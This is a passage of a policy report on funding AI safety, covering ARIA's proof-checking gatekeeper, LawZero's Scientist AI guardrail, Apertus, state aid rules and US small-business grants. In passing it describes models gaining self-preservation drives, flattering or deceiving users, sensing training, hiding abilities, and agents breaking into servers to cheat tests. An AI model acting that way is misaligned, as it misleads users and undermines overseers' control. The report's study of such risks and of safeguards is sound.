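AISI's two jobs, testing models and funding research, create a subtler risk. The institute depends on OpenAI's goodwill for early access to models, and a future round of grants could also depend on OpenAI's money. If AISI found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, managers might worry that publishing it would lead OpenAI to stop funding outside researchers. The sum is small compared with AISI's own budget of £60 million, and it goes to researchers, not to AISI's payroll. Still, the government could reduce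 the risk by asking companies to commit money for several years in advance, letting someone other than the head of testing manage the fund, and publishing how much each backer gave.

### A much larger private grant

The Alignment Project was large for its field when it began. Open Philanthropy, then the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, had given about $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Britain's first £15 million was worth about $20 million, and the final £27 million was worth about $36 million, three times what Open Philanthropy had given.

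A year later the same philanthropic funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August 2026 that Resolution had almost 30 staff and had merged with another research group, Timaeus. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment and to test the results with rigorous experiments.

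According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organisation receives $108 million as a base and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

| | Alignment Project | Grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £27 million (about $36 million) | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
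| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation, with a small budget for passing grants on |
| Way in | Open competition | Direct discussion with the funder |
| Time to award | Nearly seven months to the public announcement | Six weeks |

Even the base grant is three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The full $160 million, about £119 million, would pay for roughly 265 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. It also nearly equals the extra money AISI received in the Budget.

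Coefficient Giving could move quickly because it was judging one proposal from people it had good reason to trust. Geoffrey Irving, who helps to run Resolution, was AISI's chief scientist and had led teams at AI companies before that. One large grant can also pay for things that 60 separate grants cannot, such as a large team working together and computing power for many experiments. But a researcher unknown to the funder would have found it harder to get a first conversation. A minister who gave £119 million to one new organisation after six weeks of private talks would also face hard questions in Parliament.

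The grant also means that AISI now has to compete for senior researchers with well-funded non-profits as well as AI companies. Resolution says it pays well above the norms for universities and non-profits, though it does not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. AISI's flexible pay helped it recruit Irving from Google DeepMind, but its website still listed him as chief scientist only two months before Astral Codex Ten described his role at Resolution.

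Philanthropic funding may soon grow further, as Resolution expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If so, well-connected safety groups will need public grants less, and more of the work those grants pay for would have happened anyway. AISI would then achieve more by supporting people whom private donors are unlikely to find. It could do this through an annual open call that pays small groups in advance and admits firms on published terms.

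## Public funding for other ways of building AI

Most public money for AI safety goes to studying or testing the kind of system that large companies already sell. A government can also pay someone to build AI differently. It might back a different technical design, such as a system that makes predictions but has no goals, or a different owner, such as a group of public universities. It might also back a domestic competitor to OpenAI or Google that makes much the same products.

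Alternative development models include new designs and new owners, because both change how AI is developed. A national competitor mainly changes which country the developer is in. It may lower prices and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it is unlikely to be safer if it trains the same kind of model under the same commercial pressure.

### Safeguarded AI and the gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and ends in 2027. Under the original plan, a powerful AI system would submit its work to a "gatekeeper" rather than act on the world directly. The gatekeeper would approve only work that came with a mathematical proof of safety.

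Suppose an AI system writes software to balance an electricity grid. Engineers first build a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to demand, weather and equipment failures. They then write a safety specification, such as a requirement that the chance of a blackout stay below one in 1,000. The AI system supplies the software with a proof certificate, and a small, trusted program called a verifier checks the certificate.

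One kind of certificate is a function *V* that gives every possible state of the grid a number of zero or more. It has to meet two conditions:

*V(s) ≥ 1* in every blackout state

*E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s)* in every other state

The second condition means the number never rises on average as the grid moves from one state to the next. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching a blackout from the starting state *s₀* is at most *V(s₀)*. A starting value of 0.0005 would therefore meet the specification. Finding such a function may take an enormous search, but checking it is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project on certificates of this type, led by Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham.

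Some evidence suggests that formal proofs work for ordinary software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, cites HACMS, an American defence project whose formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and the programme is betting that AI agents can now do most of that work.

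### A programme that changed course twice

ARIA had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a team that would adapt AI models to this way of working. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025, with the work to run until the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the call shortly before the deadline.

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills without public help. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. The £18 million went to the programme's tools for modelling and proof-checking instead.

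The decision was good in terms of additionality, because the money would have paid for something companies were about to produce anyway. It was still hard on applicants, who had probably written most of their proposals by then.

In the second change, ARIA dropped a planned funding call for uses in physical systems, such as energy grids, and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. One of the early teams came from HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built models of how medicines reach patients. A firm in that position had reason to expect to compete for a second stage, but ARIA's priorities changed.

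Dalrymple became a technical adviser in 2026 and Nora Ammann took over as director. In her May 2026 plan, she wrote that the programme had changed direction partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. A call for teams to build or attack verified components closed on 1 July, and ARIA later accepted further applications for the building work on a rolling basis.

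These changes make Safeguarded AI less of an alternative to the large companies. It was first meant to change how powerful AI reaches the public, but it now builds open-source tools that the companies' own agents will use, and Dalrymple expects the companies to train future models on them. The tools could still prevent a good deal of harm by checking what conventional AI produces.

ARIA has been more open to unusual applicants than most public funders. Its theory projects are mainly at universities, but it also funds small research organisations and two independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci. Another project is by Alessandro Abate, who is also the lead scientific adviser of the EU's AI Office. The tools are open source by default, so a small firm can use them without paying for a licence. As of early December 2026, ARIA does not appear to have published a finished demonstration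 on a large real-world system.

A sister programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million for secure cooperation between AI agents. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it supports companies as well as universities and awards new grants every quarter, which suits groups that cannot wait a year for the next funding call. One strand covers "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

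### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a different kind of AI system. Bengio argues that today's training methods can give a model goals that nobody intended. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and one that learns from users' approval may start to flatter or deceive them. LawZero's proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate what is true without having goals for how people use its answers.

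*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a predictor would work. The first step, called contextualisation, rewrites the training data. If a website states that a medicine is safe, the system records that the website made this claim on a certain date. It records only direct measurements, proofs and the like as facts. The system then has to explain why people wrote what they did, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true.

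Two parts then work together. An Explainer proposes hypotheses and a Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose an AI agent wants to run a clean-up script, and the question is whether this will destroy customer records. The Explainer suggests that the script may be connected to the live database and not to a test copy. The Predictor puts the chance of that at 20%. It gives a 90% chance of losing records if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. The overall probability is

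*0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188*

or about 19%. If the Predictor had answered 5% when asked directly, the two answers would conflict, and training would penalise the inconsistency. A person can also read the hypothesis and check which database the script uses.

To act as a guardrail, the system compares the action with doing nothing. If the records had a 1% chance of being lost anyway, running the script would multiply the odds of losing them by about 23. With the limit set at ten, the guardrail would block the script.

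LawZero tries to minimise agency mainly by never rewarding the Predictor in training for the effects of its own answers, though the Predictor may forecast those effects. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training still produces a dangerous Predictor:

*P(dangerous) ≤ C × R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among any group with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which a system is unlikely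 to give by chance. The argument for a small *C* is that this training doesn't directly reward dangerous arrangements. That argument is weaker, because training routinely finds arrangements that random choice would almost never hit.

### C$300 million for a theory

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough to operate for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant that August helped raise its total funding above $35 million, as The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported. Britain's Alignment Project later gave it a grant, and the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026.

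Governments then became LawZero's largest backers by far. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries. On 16 September, they promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Germany is paying half, about €100 million, for research at a new site in Berlin, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. The plan also includes more researchers and a dedicated computing cluster in Canada. The full C$300 million is about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025.

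The results so far are mostly theoretical. The safety case sets requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished method. The experimental paper listed on LawZero's *Research* page tests existing open models and finds that they can detect when someone disturbs their internal activity. This is relevant to whether a model could notice that it is being trained, but it does not test Scientist AI. LawZero does not appear to have released a trained Scientist AI by early December.

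Private investors sometimes fund unusual designs too. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, raised $1.03 billion for a company that was then less than three months old, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March. The company promises AI that can better navigate the real world. LawZero has no shares to sell, and much of the benefit of a safer design would go to people who never pay for it. Public funding for LawZero is therefore more likely to add research that would not otherwise happen.

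The funding could also change LawZero. It chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Canadian ministers presented the investment as support for national AI capacity and good jobs as well as safety. If ministers later want a product to show voters, LawZero may have to choose between a commercial chatbot and slower research. The governments could reduce this risk by tying each payment to a published experiment, such as a test of whether the guardrail predicts harm better than an ordinary model of the same size.

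### Can either approach work outside the laboratory?

A proof covers only the harms someone has written down. The grid software could keep the blackout risk below one in 1,000 and still cut power to the same poor district every winter. To address this, ARIA funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, along with research on how affected groups can agree on acceptable risks. LawZero can describe harm in ordinary language, which is more flexible than a formula. But Bengio and colleagues accept that their system is not guaranteed to find moral truth, so people would still have to decide which harms count and where to set the limit.

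Both approaches also depend on an accurate model of the world. The grid certificate doesn't cover types of failure missing from the model. ARIA plans to compare the model with live observations and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. Scientist AI learns its model from data, so nobody has to write it by hand, but its safety case is meant to show only that the system will be safe according to the available evidence. If there is too little evidence about a new hazard, even an honest Predictor can miss it. To address this, LawZero proposes leaving wide safety margins and having the system refuse to answer when uncertainty is high.

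This doubt is less serious for software, because a program's behaviour follows exact rules that a model can capture. ARIA's move from power grids to cybersecurity therefore made its task easier as well as more urgent.

The Predictor's probabilities may also be inconsistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that language models have broken simple laws of probability in earlier tests, for example by rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. LawZero expects quick answers to have this problem and uses the Explainer to correct them, which depends on the Explainer finding the right hypotheses. A model might also contain information it cannot put into words, a problem that Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

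The hardest doubt about Scientist AI is whether it would be useful. Companies buy agents that write code and complete tasks, while Scientist AI only answers questions. LawZero replies in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the system can guard other companies' agents and speed up research. Separate, auditable code can also use its predictions to take actions. But the safety case does not cover agents built on the Predictor, which are the products most likely to compete with today's agents.

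A guardrail may also be slow. If it weighed 20 hypotheses for each action and needed three probabilities for each hypothesis, an agent that took 1,000 actions would require 60,000 calls to the Predictor. Checking only risky actions would reduce the number of calls, but would first require a way to identify those actions. A company under competitive pressure might leave the guardrail out, and ARIA no longer expects timely agreement to require one. Public funding can therefore make a safer design available, but regulators may still have to make companies use it.

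### Apertus and public ownership

A public body can build and own AI without changing how it is designed. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in a 2023 essay, *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security), that the US government should develop its own models. They wrote that funding start-ups would not break the dominance of large technology companies, because those companies sell the start-ups computing power and often buy them. Non-profits can also change course, as OpenAI did. Schneier and Sanders conceded that public AI might be slower and of lower quality, but thought wider access was worth it.

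Switzerland has tried something close to this. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. Its makers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their text, even where older copies of the pages were available.

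A standard rule of thumb estimates the training computation:

*6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold in California's and New York's frontier laws. In their technical report, the developers put the training at roughly 6 million processor-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. At a commercial rent of $2 to $3 per processor-hour, the final run would have cost $12 million to $18 million. The full cost was higher because this excludes salaries, failed experiments and the smaller version. Two years earlier, Schneier and Sanders had put the cost of a competitive training run at more than $100 million.

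At its release, Apertus was among the best models whose developers had published their data and methods. In the developers' tests of general language understanding, it roughly matched Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming. The September 2025 version is now far behind the leading models. A public project needs money for a new model every year or so to remain useful as an everyday assistant, and one successful launch does not guarantee that funding.

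Being behind matters less for safety research. Apertus comes with its weights, training code, instructions for rebuilding the training data, and copies saved during training. If the finished model gives dangerous advice, a researcher can check these copies to find when the behavior appeared, search the data for a likely source, and train a small model without that material to see whether the behavior disappears. Someone who can only send questions to a company's model can do none of this. Many companies publish weights but keep their data secret, which rules out the last two steps.

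Old and small models like Apertus may not show behaviours that appear only in highly capable agents, such as breaking into another company's servers to cheat on a test. Anyone can also remove the safety training from an open model, although that adds little danger when stronger open models are already available.

### National competitors

Canada, for example, has backed a national competitor, Cohere, a private company that builds language models for businesses. In December 2024 the government promised it C$240 million to help attract investment for a new data centre (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024). The announcement stressed domestic computing power and Canada's place in a global race. The money may well strengthen competition, but on its own it gives Cohere no new reason to build safer models.

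Britain's October 2026 Budget added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which is to focus on physical and industrial AI, such as robots and factory systems. It also provided £80 million for buying research from British companies, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry association techUK. The research procurement has also been put at £60 million, but that figure may exclude part of the scheme or result from confusion with the fund.

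The fund's new £60 million (about $80 million) is less than a tenth of what LeCun's company raised in one round. It is enough to buy a dozen stakes of £5 million each, but too little to create a British rival to OpenAI. techUK calls the money modest and thinks its value will depend on whether the fund can help young firms win government contracts after a successful pilot.

Security is one argument for national competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to some American models in September 2026 because the US government asked the companies to hold them back. A foreign government could not so easily stop a British company from sharing its models. If the Sovereign AI Fund required the companies it invests in to give the institute early access, Britain would gain some safety even from an otherwise conventional company. Without such conditions, a new competitor mostly adds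 to the number of companies regulators have to supervise.

### The state as first customer

A grant pays for research the applicant proposes, and the government usually has no plan to use the result. In research procurement, a public body describes a problem and pays companies to solve it.

Suppose the health service needs a tool that detects when a diagnostic AI system becomes less accurate. It could pay five firms £100,000 each to test their ideas, then pay the best two £1 million each to build prototypes. The total would be £2.5 million, the same as five grants of £500,000. But the health service would have two working tools to compare, and both firms would have tested theirs on real hospital data. If the service then bought one, its developer would also have a customer to show investors.

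Government purchasing suits firms whose product has an obvious user in government, such as auditing tools or secure software. It is a poor way to fund LawZero's mathematics, which no department needs this year. Officials may also ask for something close to existing products, because those are easier to describe and defend. Grants are better for ideas whose use is still unclear.

Procurement helps small firms only if they can get through the process. techUK says the design of contracts has long kept companies out, and it wants the scheme to judge firms by what they build, whom they employ and what they invest in Britain. The scheme now covers AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems), so safety firms can compete for part of the money.

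Buying research also gives the state more influence than buying a finished product. Schneier and Sanders objected that a government learns little about how a company trained its model if it only licenses the model. A research contract can require the company to hand over its test results and training records from the start.

### What state aid rules allow

Laws in Europe limit how governments can fund the AI companies they prefer. EU law generally bans state aid, which is public support that gives selected businesses an advantage and could distort competition and trade between member states. Britain has similar but looser rules under its Subsidy Control Act 2022. Both systems exempt small awards.

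| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for small awards | €300,000 from one member state over three years | £315,000 over the current and two previous financial years |
| What counts towards it | All small awards to the same group of companies | All small awards to the same group of companies |
| Larger awards | The Commission must approve them unless an exemption applies | The public body assesses the award itself against principles in the Act |

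The EU exempts many research grants above its small-award limit, but it caps the share of the cost that the state can pay. Under the exemption due to expire at the end of 2026, a small firm can normally get up to 70% of the cost of industrial research, so it would have to find at least €300,000 itself for a €1 million project. A large company can do that easily, but a start-up may have to give up the grant. Fundamental research can receive full funding, which helps safety groups whose work falls into that category.

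The same exemption excludes firms in financial difficulty, which can include a company that has lost more than half of its capital. Many healthy start-ups fit this description because they spend investors' money for years before they earn any. The test does not apply to small firms less than three years old, so the problem begins just as a research company may be ready for a larger project.

The average Alignment Project grant, £450,000, would exceed Britain's small-award limit if it went to a firm doing commercial work. The public body awarding it would then have to show that the grant served a public purpose, was proportionate and changed what the firm did. It can make this assessment once for a whole grant scheme instead of for each award. The largest subsidies, originally those of £10 million or more, also need an advisory review by the competition authority.

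These rules mostly concern economic activity. A university or non-profit that does independent research and publishes the results widely can usually receive public money without it counting as aid. This helps LawZero while it does research. Once it sells guardrails to companies, it will have to keep separate accounts so that public money does not subsidise the sales.

Germany's €100 million for LawZero far exceeds the small-award limit, and whether it counts as state aid depends on how commercial the work in Berlin will be. EU state aid rules could still apply even if some of the money is spent in Canada. In January 2026 the Commission approved a German plan to spend €200 million on hydrogen production there, according to MLex's *Germany's €200m funding for Canadian renewable hydrogen project approved in EU* (2026).

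Buying research is often legally simpler than subsidizing it. If a public body runs an open competition and pays a market price, the winner normally gets no special advantage, so the contract is not a subsidy. This does not hold if the contract is written so that only one national company could win. It is therefore legally easier to fund safe-by-design AI through an open call, which an unknown firm can enter, than to pick a national champion.

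## US research grants to small firms

The US Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme in 1982 to strengthen the high-technology sector and support small firms. The programme is not specific to AI, but it is old and large enough for economists to have measured what small public grants achieve, and many other governments have copied it. SBIR and a smaller sister programme for joint projects with research institutions have together paid more than $81 billion to over 34,000 firms, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026).

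Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research by outsiders must set aside 3.2% of that spending for the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) counts 11 such agencies, which awarded $4.4 billion in the 2022 fiscal year.

### Two phases and a six-month gap

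A firm first applies for a small Phase 1 award to test whether its idea works, which usually takes less than a year. If it makes progress, it can apply for a Phase 2 award to develop the idea over about two years. Agencies set their own award limits. NASA raised its limits in 2026 to $225,000 for Phase 1 and $1.275 million for Phase 2, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA shifts SBIR/STTR to BAA model with higher funding caps* (2026). In Phase 3, the firm sells its product, normally without SBIR money.

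The government takes no shares in the firm, and the firm keeps its intellectual property. The firm also doesn't have to contribute its own money, which the EU's exemption for research aid often requires. However, only for-profit companies can apply, and they must be mostly American-owned and have no more than about 500 employees.

The programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards. FedScoop's *House passes 5-year reauthorization to fund small business tech programs* reports that the lapse froze nearly $6 billion. President Trump signed a law on 13 April 2026 that restored the programme until 30 September 2031. A firm spending $25,000 a month would have spent more than $150,000 during the lapse, about as much as a typical first award. The law lets agencies spend money left over from 2026 in 2027, but this helps only firms that survived the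 lapse.

The new law also requires stricter checks for foreign influence. An agency must reject a firm if it finds a serious security risk, such as certain links to a company on the US list of Chinese military companies. The agency must also tell the firm why.

### Comparing the last winner with the first loser

Officials try to fund the best firms, so a simple comparison of winners and losers would exaggerate what the grants achieve. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell avoided this problem by using the Energy Department's confidential rankings of applicants. If 11 firms enter a competition on wave power and two win, the firms ranked second and third are probably about equally good, but only the second gets a grant. If firms just above the cut-off do much better than those just below it across hundreds of competitions, the grant is the most likely reason.

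The method works only if nobody can push a favourite over the line. Energy officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the cut-off. Howell also checked that firms on either side of it looked alike before the award. In simplified form, the calculation is

*Y = a + β × Award + γ × Rank*

where *Y* is an outcome, such as whether the firm later raised venture capital, and *a* is the starting level for that competition. *Award* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The last term allows for better-ranked firms doing better anyway, which leaves *β* as the effect of the grant.

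First-phase grants had large effects. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier draft, found that a grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. A later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It found that winners had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without a grant. Their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, rose by about 250% relative to an average of 12.

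Second-phase grants of up to $1 million did much less. They doubled citation-weighted patents from an average of 20, so each grant added about 20, compared with about 30 for a first-phase grant. Per dollar, first-phase grants added about ten times as many. Howell found that second-phase grants had no clear effect on jobs, revenue or wages, and little or none on venture capital.

The second-phase results are less reliable because each competition had too few applicants for the cut-off method, so Howell had to compare winners with losers more directly. But that comparison should make the grants look better than they are, so it can't easily explain why they seemed to do so little. The weak results are more likely due to which firms applied. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises this research, almost 40% of first-phase winners never applied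 for the second phase, and firms that had raised venture capital were especially likely to drop out. The rules barred firms from changing their business strategy or being mostly owned by investors.

### Money for a prototype

Howell doubts that investors backed the winners because a government award looked like a mark of quality. Her reason is that the department's rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors could learn little about a firm's prospects from an award. Nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists she interviewed agreed. Santoleri et al. similarly found that firms in a European grant scheme did not improve when they received a quality label without any money.

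The grant seems to have helped mainly by paying for a first working test. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that aims to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a first-phase grant in May 2011 and used it for modelling and prototype tests. Six months later it raised $1.6 million from investors, which its chief executive partly credited to the tests.

The youngest firms and those in newer industries, such as solar and wind, gained most from the grants. Each SBIR award a firm had already won reduced the effect of a new one on its patents by about 20%. Howell therefore recommended moving money from second-phase to first-phase grants, and from regular winners to first-time applicants.

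Congress has since added much larger "strategic breakthrough" awards for bringing proven technology to market. Under the 2026 law, a firm can receive up to $30 million if it raises the same amount elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit on an agency's total spending on these awards at 0.5% of its SBIR money. That would have been $22 million across all 11 agencies in 2022, too little for even one full award. Mondaq's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* puts the limit at 0.5% of an agency's whole outside research budget, which is more plausible and equals about 16% of the SBIR set-aside.

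### Narrow and open topics at the Air Force

The Air Force traditionally told firms exactly what it wanted, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology that might be useful to it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches using the same cut-off method. Both kinds of competition used the same review process and sometimes the same reviewers, which makes the comparison fairer. The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

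| | Narrow topics | Open topics |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase award | About $150,000 for nine months | About $50,000 for three months |
| Average proposals per competition | 14 | 275 |
| Proposals for each award | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Applicants with earlier venture funding | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Applicants with an earlier defence contract | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| Effect of winning on later military contracts outside SBIR | No clear effect | Up 11 percentage points |
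| Effect on later venture funding | No clear effect | Up 12 points |
| Effect on having a later patent | No gain | Up 9 points |
| Effect on winning at least two more SBIR awards | Up 9 points | No clear effect |

Firms that applied under open topics were somewhat smaller than those that applied under narrow ones, and more of them came from technology centres such as Silicon Valley. Women and members of minorities owned a smaller share of these firms. Nearly half of open proposals won, compared with about one in six under narrow topics. The defence company Anduril, founded in 2017, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

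Open topics probably reached newer firms because these firms could offer products they were already building for other customers. A start-up with software for commercial drones might never look through a list of military requirements, or might not find an item on it that matched its product. An open topic let such a firm suggest a military use the Air Force had not thought of.

Howell and colleagues tested whether openness itself helped or the Air Force simply attracted better firms. The results held after they allowed for firms' age, size and type of technology. Among 507 firms that had tried narrow topics before applying to an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the traditional programme, awards under less specific topics also increased patenting more. The gain in venture funding may depend more on the type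 of firm, because it was smaller and less certain among those 507. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size.

### Why some firms keep winning

Critics call companies that live on a long series of these awards "SBIR mills". Howell and colleagues compared firms just above and just below the cut-off and found that winning a narrow award made further awards more likely, so quality alone does not explain the pattern. They suggest that winners gain a reputation and staff who specialise in applying for awards. The military also offers so many similar contracts that a small research company can live on them without selling anything else.

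The cost of applying also favors experienced applicants. An SBIR application can take one or two employees two months. If each costs $10,000 a month, the firm spends $20,000 to $40,000. Department of Energy competitions had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners on average, so a $150,000 award had an expected value of about $23,000 to a typical applicant. A newcomer could easily spend more than that on applying, though the chance of a second-phase grant might still make the application worthwhile. A company that has applied 50 times, as seven firms in the department's data had, can reuse much of its text.

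Open topics seem to have avoided this problem at first. Nearly all applicants to the open competitions in 2020 were new to the programme, compared with about 60% of applicants to the narrow ones in 2019. But the open competitions were only two years old, so firms had had little time to become regular applicants.

The 2026 law limits repeat winners more directly. Starting in fiscal year 2027, every agency must cap the number of proposals a firm can submit. The health department has set its cap at nine a year, according to NIH's *Notice of Information*. A three-person company is unlikely to write nine proposals in a year, so the cap mainly affects firms that submit many.

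The Small Business Administration, which coordinates the programme, has also proposed a revenue test in its *Updated Minimum Performance Standards for Commercialization* (2026), due to take effect on 15 November. A firm with more than 25 second-phase awards in five years would have to earn at least a third of its revenue outside SBIR, rising to half in the 2028 assessment. A firm that fell short could not apply for new first-phase awards for a year. The test is lenient, since a firm could collect 25 awards of $1 million each without facing it. Other government contracts would count as outside revenue, which would help a company that sold AI tests to public agencies meet the requirement.

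### What a safety funder could borrow

The case for small first awards applies fairly well to AI safety. A funder with $10 million could fund 30 ideas at $150,000 each and still give five of the groups $1.1 million each to continue. Britain's Alignment Project made 60 awards averaging about £450,000. The same money would have paid for about 240 first awards the size of SBIR's.

However, the doubts about second-phase grants should not carry over to AI safety research. Many of the best energy firms skipped the second phase because investors had already funded them. A non-profit with a promising way to detect deception in AI models cannot sell shares, and a second grant may be its only way to run a full-scale experiment. The prospect of a second grant may also help make the first one effective, as Howell and colleagues suggest for the Air Force.

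Open topics suit a field in which officials do not know which methods will work, or in which a detailed request could be outdated before anyone answers it. ARIA cancelled an £18 million call for that reason. A narrow contract is better when an agency knows what it needs, such as a secure machine for testing unreleased models. An open safety call would also need reviewers who could spot ordinary product development presented as safety research.

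The evidence for fast decisions is weaker, because neither study tested how speed affects results. The Air Force ran open competitions three times a year, so a rejected firm could try again within months, but Howell and colleagues did not separate the effect of this frequency from the effect of openness. The argument for speed is mostly about cash flow. The 2026 law gives agencies 90 days to sign contracts for the new breakthrough awards, but a firm seeking its first $150,000 is usually the least able to wait.

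### Success without a customer

Energy and defence firms hope to sell what they develop, but much safety research has no paying customer. If a small group published a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities, investors would have little to gain from the free method, and a study that measured success by venture funding would count the group's grant as a failure. A firm that used its grant to build a faster AI agent might raise millions and count as a success without making anything safer. Patents are no better as a measure, because a patent can keep other developers from using a safety method.

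The Air Force results also depended partly on a very large potential buyer. A firm with an open award could show investors that the military was interested, and the military might then buy its product. A safety grant offers no such prospect unless governments or auditors buy the tools, although compulsory audits could create some demand. Energy firms did well without a government customer, but they could hope to sell to private customers.

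The Air Force study's measure of adoption would be easier to adapt. A safety funder could check two years later whether a developer, auditor or public testing body was using a group's method, and make the same check for applicants that narrowly missed out. It should also look for effects on other groups. Cohen et al. (2026) report that Energy Department awards can lead other firms to develop related technology, a benefit that the winner's revenue does not show. The funder would need to keep its scores and the names of losing applicants. The Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of such records in 2016, which left a gap in the study.

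### Federal grants for AI safety

The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the clearest federal effort to fund AI safety research by name, a programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Under a 2023 call, it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, all led by universities. NSF's list includes no small firms. Many of the projects concerned robots, self-driving cars or power systems, while one at Harvard dealt with generative AI. Philanthropy paid for part of the programme, through a $5 million grant recommended by Open Philanthropy. NSF has since archived the call.

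The average award was about $1 million, close to the size of a second-phase SBIR grant. The same $10.9 million could have paid for 72 first-phase awards of $150,000. That might have brought in more new groups, but $150,000 would have been too little for the multi-year theoretical work that several of the universities proposed.

SBIR is another possible source of funding for small safety companies. NSF makes all its SBIR awards through open topics, so a firm with a new way to test AI agents could apply without waiting for NSF to request one. Reserving 1% of the 11 agencies' SBIR money for AI safety would provide about $44 million a year at 2022 levels, four times the NSF round, and would not require a new appropriation from Congress. Non-profits still could not apply on their own, but some could join a company's project as its research partner through the sister programme.

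## Subsidised computing power

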